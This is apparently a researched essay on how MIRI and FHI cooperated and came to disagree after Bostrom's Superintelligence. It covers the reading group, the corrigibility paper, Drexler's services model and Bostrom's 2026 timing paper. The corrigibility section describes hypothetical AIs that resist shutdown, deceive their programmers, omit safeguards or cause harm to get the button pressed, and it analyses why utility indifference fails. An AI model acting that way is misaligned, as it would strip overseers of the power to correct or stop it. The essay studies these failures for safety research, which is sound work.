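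The comments turned to whether more minds produce more science. One participant had counted significant advances in four lists, found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and concluded that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing because the community cannot absorb their work. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. A physicist described doing a simple experiment on graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, and then finding that each later experiment in the field had to be much harder. The physicist also asked whether anyone expected science to continue at its present pace with as few researchers as in the 1700s. The disagreement matters for an intelligence explosion because better organisation could solve the problem of absorbing new work, but even a superintelligence might run out of easy discoveries.

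Some objections were about how well the book would persuade outsiders. The book opens with a fable about sparrows who go looking for an owl chick to raise as a helper before they know how to tame an owl. In the discussion under the first weekly post in *Superintelligence Reading Group* (Grace, 2014), one participant praised the fable as a clear introduction to AI risk, then tested it on a group of acquaintances. Most thought it was about the futility of bending nature to human wishes, even though they could see the book's title. Another participant liked Bostrom's warning that much of the book was probably wrong, and proposed a contest to find the weakest argument in each chapter.

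The clearest disagreement that week was between Christiano and another reader, who thought that a lone genius with limited resources was not very dangerous. Christiano replied that a very capable person with completely alien values would harm the world roughly in proportion to their share of its productive capacity, so someone with 0.001 per cent of that capacity would make the world about 0.001 per cent worse. He thought this was enough reason to worry about machines with human-level abilities. His claim is much milder than the takeover scenario in week 8.

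### Counting the comments

The number of comments fell sharply as the group went on, according to the index in LessWrong's *Reading Group*.

| Weeks | Subject | Comments on each post, in order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Past progress, forecasts, routes to superintelligence and its forms | 233, 109, 139, 139, 114 | 734 |
| 6–10 | Speed of takeoff, power and goals | 68, 60, 96, 80, 33 | 337 |
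| 11–16 | How AI could go wrong, and how to control it | 50, 51, 48, 28, 30, 38 | 245 |
| 17–19 | A world with many AIs | 38, 52, 35 | 125 |
| 20–25 | Giving an AI good values | 21, 33, 11, 98, 47, 12 | 222 |
| 26–29 | Strategy | 21, 21, 21, 27 | 90 |

The first five posts drew 42 per cent of the 1,753 comments, but the subject also mattered. The post on coherent extrapolated volition in week 23 drew 98 comments, the most since week 5. The post just before it had drawn the fewest of all.

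Comments are a poor measure of how many people took part. About 45 named accounts commented in the first week, and Grace wrote about 40 of the 233 comments, including her discussion questions. Some readers voted without commenting. The first post has a score of 43, the second 17, and later posts between 9 and 24, with 14 for the last. This suggests that after the first week the group lost commenters faster than readers.

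Grace had planned to turn her notes, and some of the participants' contributions, into a final reading guide. It probably never appeared, since MIRI's page of her posts has only the announcement of the group, though MIRI could have published a guide elsewhere or under another name. In 2025 MIRI tried something less demanding for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. In *yams's shortform*, yams invited existing reading groups to apply to MIRI for study questions, facilitation or copies of the book.

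### Sales and praise

*Superintelligence* sold over 250,000 copies and appeared in 31 languages, according to the University of Oxford's *AI* (2021). Oxford had a reason to stress the book's success, because the document is a case study for the exercise that helps decide how much public research money British universities receive. The sales figure is plausible for a *New York Times* bestseller. The claim that the book "reached over 7,000,000 people" is weaker, because that number matches the combined views of Bostrom's TED talk on TED's site (4.8 million) and YouTube (2.2 million). Some people will have watched the talk twice, and many will never have opened the book.

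Musk called Superintelligence "worth reading" and urged people to be "super careful with AI". Bill Gates endorsed it too, and Sam Altman, who later co-founded OpenAI, recommended it on his blog in 2015. Oxford also reports that the head of Open Philanthropy said the book helped convince him that AI risk was important. This was Karnofsky, who had been in the room when Muehlhauser mentioned his reading group on the draft.

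MIRI's founder, Yudkowsky, recommended *Superintelligence* as a textbook. In *Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence*, he describes it as the "original only book-form introduction" to the basics of AI alignment theory, the study of how to give AI systems the right goals. Whether it was the only one depends on what counts as theory. Barrat's book was journalism, and earlier in 2014 MIRI had published *Smarter Than Us*, a short popular book by FHI's Armstrong. Neither covers the subject in nearly as much detail as Bostrom's book.

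There is no evidence that MIRI's promotion measurably increased the book's sales. Oxford does not mention MIRI in its case study. Musk's recommendation and a report in *The Economist* both date from early August 2014, before MIRI announced the reading group, and Musk already knew Bostrom. About 45 people commented in the group's first week. Even if all of them, and ten silent readers for each, had bought a copy because of MIRI, they would account for only about 0.2 per cent of sales. MIRI may have had more effect on who studied the book closely, since it brought the draft to mathematicians who were already working on AI safety.

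## How did the cooperation develop after 2014, and where do the two sides now disagree?

In the months after *Superintelligence* came out, researchers from MIRI and FHI published a joint paper on how to build an AI that lets people switch it off. They examined a method from Oxford that Armstrong (2010) had described in *Utility indifference*. Armstrong imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person with a detonator, ready to destroy it at the first hint of betrayal. The detonator offers little protection, because a clever enough AI would take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to being destroyed, so that it would gain nothing by interfering.

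### The shutdown button

MIRI released the joint paper in October 2014. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2014), credits Armstrong and the institute's Friendly AI team (Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Nate Soares). *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI corrigible if it at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not deceive or manipulate them, and it should repair its safety measures or report that they are broken. Any new systems it builds must also be corrigible.

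Instrumental convergence gives almost any AI an incentive to resist shutdown. Soares and colleagues thought it was a mistake to leave that incentive in place and penalize deception, because the AI would then look for deceptions the penalties didn't cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They wanted to remove the incentive, and Armstrong's method was the obvious candidate.

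In their model the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. Uₙ measures how well the outcome serves the agent's normal goal, and Uₛ measures how well it has shut down. The agent maximises a combination of the two:

- If nobody presses the button, U = Uₙ.
- If somebody presses it, U = Uₛ + f.
- f = (expected Uₙ if nobody presses) − (expected Uₛ if somebody presses).

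Suppose normal work is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 2. Without f, the agent loses 8 when someone presses the button, so it has a reason to stop them. Raising the value of shutdown to 15 would be no better, because the agent might then misbehave to get itself switched off. With f = 8, the agent gets 10 either way and has no reason to put any effort into influencing the programmers. Once someone presses the button, the agent shuts down, because f is fixed by then and the agent can only do better by scoring higher on Uₛ.

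Soares and colleagues nevertheless judged the method insufficient. In one of their examples, an agent writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machines obey the button would lower the agent's utility by 0.1, and that machines which ignore the button would reduce the value of a shutdown from 2 to −100. The agent should obviously accept the loss of 0.1. But if it doesn't, f rises to 110 and the agent still gets 10 whether or not the button is pressed, whereas with the safeguard it would get 9.9. It therefore leaves the safeguard out, however dangerous that is.

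In another example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so normal work appears to be worth 10, and the agent is compensated with 10 after tails too. An agent that can't reach its own button might do something destructive after bad news to make the programmers press it.

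The coin problem might be fixable with a different way of reasoning about what would have happened, but Soares and colleagues thought the machinery problem was harder because it comes from the compensation itself. They also pointed out that nobody had defined a safe shutdown. For example, an AI halfway through constructing a building could endanger people by stopping every machine at once.

For the technique, Soares and colleagues cite a companion paper, Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), instead of the 2010 report. In it, Armstrong asks how to stop an AI from manipulating the process by which it learns its values. According to Soares and colleagues, his version avoids the machinery failure but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and accept bad gambles. *Forum digest* (2015), a summary for researchers published that March, describes the joint paper as analysing "a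 version of" Armstrong's utility indifference. That description seems right, since the mechanism was Armstrong's and the joint paper put it into a broader problem and showed where it fails.

### Shared grants and a survey

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, gave out research grants funded mostly by Elon Musk. Owain Evans at FHI received $227,212 for a project with MIRI's Jessica Taylor on how an AI could infer people's values from their often irrational choices. MIRI received $299,310, including $49,310 for AI Impacts, Katja Grace's project on forecasting AI and its effects.

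Accounts differ on whether AI Impacts came from MIRI or FHI. MIRI is the more likely answer, since Grace started the project with Paul Christiano in 2014 while working for MIRI, which also received the project's grant. The confusion probably arose because Grace listed both FHI and AI Impacts as affiliations on the project's best-known study, a survey of AI researchers published in 2017 with Evans and three others. The 352 researchers who responded gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2061 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, the date was 2047. In both surveys, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent, far lower than MIRI's leaders think it is.

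### Drexler's alternative

One of the strongest challenges to MIRI's picture of AI came from Eric Drexler at FHI, who had advised Bostrom on *Superintelligence*. In his FHI report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that advanced AI need not be a single agent with goals of its own. Companies develop AI to do particular tasks, such as translating, designing parts or writing software. Drexler expected them to automate more and more tasks, including AI research, until these AI services together could do anything a superintelligence could. A service can be superhuman at its task and still stop when it has finished. AI could therefore speed up AI research without any system that improves itself or tries to preserve itself. Drexler did not deny that someone could build a dangerous agent, but thought people would have powerful services to help them deal with it.

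Yudkowsky had answered a similar proposal in 2012, when Karnofsky suggested building AI as a tool that gives advice and leaves the decisions to people. He replied that the danger is in the search for effective plans, because a system that searches through huge numbers of them for the one that scores best may choose one with terrible side effects, and the people who carry it out may not understand it well enough to notice. Bostrom made much the same point about tools in *Superintelligence*. MIRI's researchers also expect that hard, open-ended work, such as original science, requires systems that keep pursuing an aim when they run into obstacles, and that such systems will outcompete ones that need constant direction.

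Drexler showed that superintelligence could take forms other than the single agent that many earlier arguments assumed. But he did not show that companies would stick to bounded services when agents are more useful. Companies now sell AI agents that work through long tasks on their own, as one would expect from MIRI's argument. However, they mostly run these agents as many separate copies with limited assignments, which is closer to Drexler's picture.

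### Two endings

Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024. Its Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Bostrom called this "death by bureaucracy" (Al-Sibai, 2025, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*). Al-Sibai also mentions a racist email Bostrom wrote in the 1990s, which came to light in 2023, but the freeze had begun well before that. After the closure, Bostrom founded a nonprofit, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

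MIRI survived but changed its work. Its leaders had come to doubt that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and in January 2024 they announced that they would put public communication and policy ahead of research. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, someone writing for the institute cited the book and its publicity as evidence that MIRI could succeed at things it had never tried.

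The new book warns of the same basic danger as *Superintelligence*: an AI much smarter than people pursues goals that aren't ours, and we can't stop it. The books differ mainly in where those goals come from. Bostrom's typical AI pursues the goal its programmers wrote down, such as making paperclips, with disastrous results. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers train modern AI without choosing its goals, so it will end up with strange preferences that only loosely resemble what the training rewarded, much as people evolved to like sugar and then invented sweeteners with no calories.

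The books also differ in confidence. Bostrom hedged heavily and spent several chapters on ways to control an AI or give it good values. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and that the only sensible response is to stop. Their argument fits current AI better than Bostrom's does, but that doesn't justify so much more confidence. Even if nobody can choose an AI's goals precisely, the goals it acquires won't necessarily be fatal.

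### Bostrom's case for moving fast

Bostrom has meanwhile moved the other way, at least in emphasis. In February 2026, he argued in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people alive today might be better off if superintelligence came soon, even at a high risk of extinction. He responds to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by saying that one could equally claim "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

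His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never doing so. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on how much life there is to gain. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

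Waiting is also an option, since safety research could reduce the risk while people go on dying of other causes. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after (1/40 and 1/1,400) and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about nine years. At that point there would still be a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone.

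The waits are longer if people care less about years in the distant future. The table shows some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with a discount rate of 3 per cent a year.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Never | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 29 years | 97 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11 years | 18 years |
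| 50% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He expects it to improve quickly once the first AI capable of becoming superintelligent exists, because researchers can test the real system and use it in their work, and then to slow after a year or so as the easy gains run out. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build such a system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

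In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom already considered whether to speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence. A passage in *Superintelligence* is headed "The person-affecting perspective favors speed" (p. 245). That perspective counts only the interests of people who already exist, and Bostrom wrote that they have more reason to hurry because almost all of them will otherwise be dead within a century. But in the book as a whole he took the impersonal perspective, which also counts everyone who might live in the future, and he ended by calling the reduction of existential risk our principal moral priority from that perspective. The 2026 paper makes the argument from that short aside its main subject and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work.

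Many readers thought this choice decided the answer in advance. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic compared the person-affecting view to that of a sociopath who would kill anyone to avoid dying. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible ethics and was worth examining separately. He said his earlier papers had examined the impersonal view separately too. This is a fair defence of the method, but readers can easily take the paper's surgery comparison as an answer to the whole question.

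Another reader found a problem that remains even if only existing people matter. Bostrom notes that the risk of doom could also stand for the share of people who die. Under the model, it would then be better to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, since the average would be 42 years instead of 40. Others objected that he left out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI.

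Someone in the discussion also predicted that people would quote the paper as vague support for acceleration, whatever its caveats. Within days, Clark (2026) summarised it in *Import AI 445* under the headline "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", although the next line mentioned a late pause. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who had once suggested that *Superintelligence* might prove the most important alarm bell ever, calls the paper's position accelerationism in *Full speed ahead* and finds it "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

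### Where the premises differ

Bostrom and MIRI's leaders both think it would be a tragedy if nobody ever built superintelligence. According to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a blog post about Bostrom's public remarks, Yudkowsky and others at MIRI say so periodically. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a long delay in which genetically engineered geniuses would work on the problem.

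Much of the disagreement is about probabilities. For someone who puts the risk at 99 per cent and expects it to fall by 1 per cent a year, Bostrom's table gives a wait of 97 years, or about 36 years without discounting. So under MIRI's assumptions, his model supports a very long halt. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't need to appeal to future generations, because they expect superintelligence to kill the people whose lives Bostrom wants to extend.

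The disagreement over the late burst of safety progress matters at least as much. Bostrom thinks researchers will learn most once they have the real system. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that researchers can no longer learn from mistakes at that point, because methods tested on weaker AIs have to work the first time on one that could kill everyone. If they are right, a short pause at the end would achieve little. Bostrom's view is more plausible if AI becomes dangerous gradually and failures show up in tests, but his model assumes the burst instead of explaining why it would happen.

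They also disagree about what a halt would do. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, discussed an international agreement in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, push development into secret military projects, or become permanent. He also worries that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so progress would be explosive when it ended.

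MIRI's proposal partly addresses that last worry, since the ban would also cover chips and algorithms. But a ban that broad needs stricter enforcement, which increases two of the other dangers Bostrom mentions, a global police apparatus and a permanent halt. He prefers that a leading company use its head start for extra safety work, though he concedes that any lead is now only a few months. He can also imagine the United States and China suspending large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

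In his paper, Bostrom argues with Yudkowsky and Soares by name, but so far most of the criticism of it has come from other readers. MIRI's side has had a more direct exchange with another Oxford philosopher, William MacAskill. In the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill says that the option to slow AI down in future would be extremely valuable.

Dario Amodei, one of the three people who questioned MIRI's strategy in 2013, now runs the AI company Anthropic and takes a position between the two sides. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he lists the same medical benefits that Bostrom hopes for, but argues that companies must now improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up.
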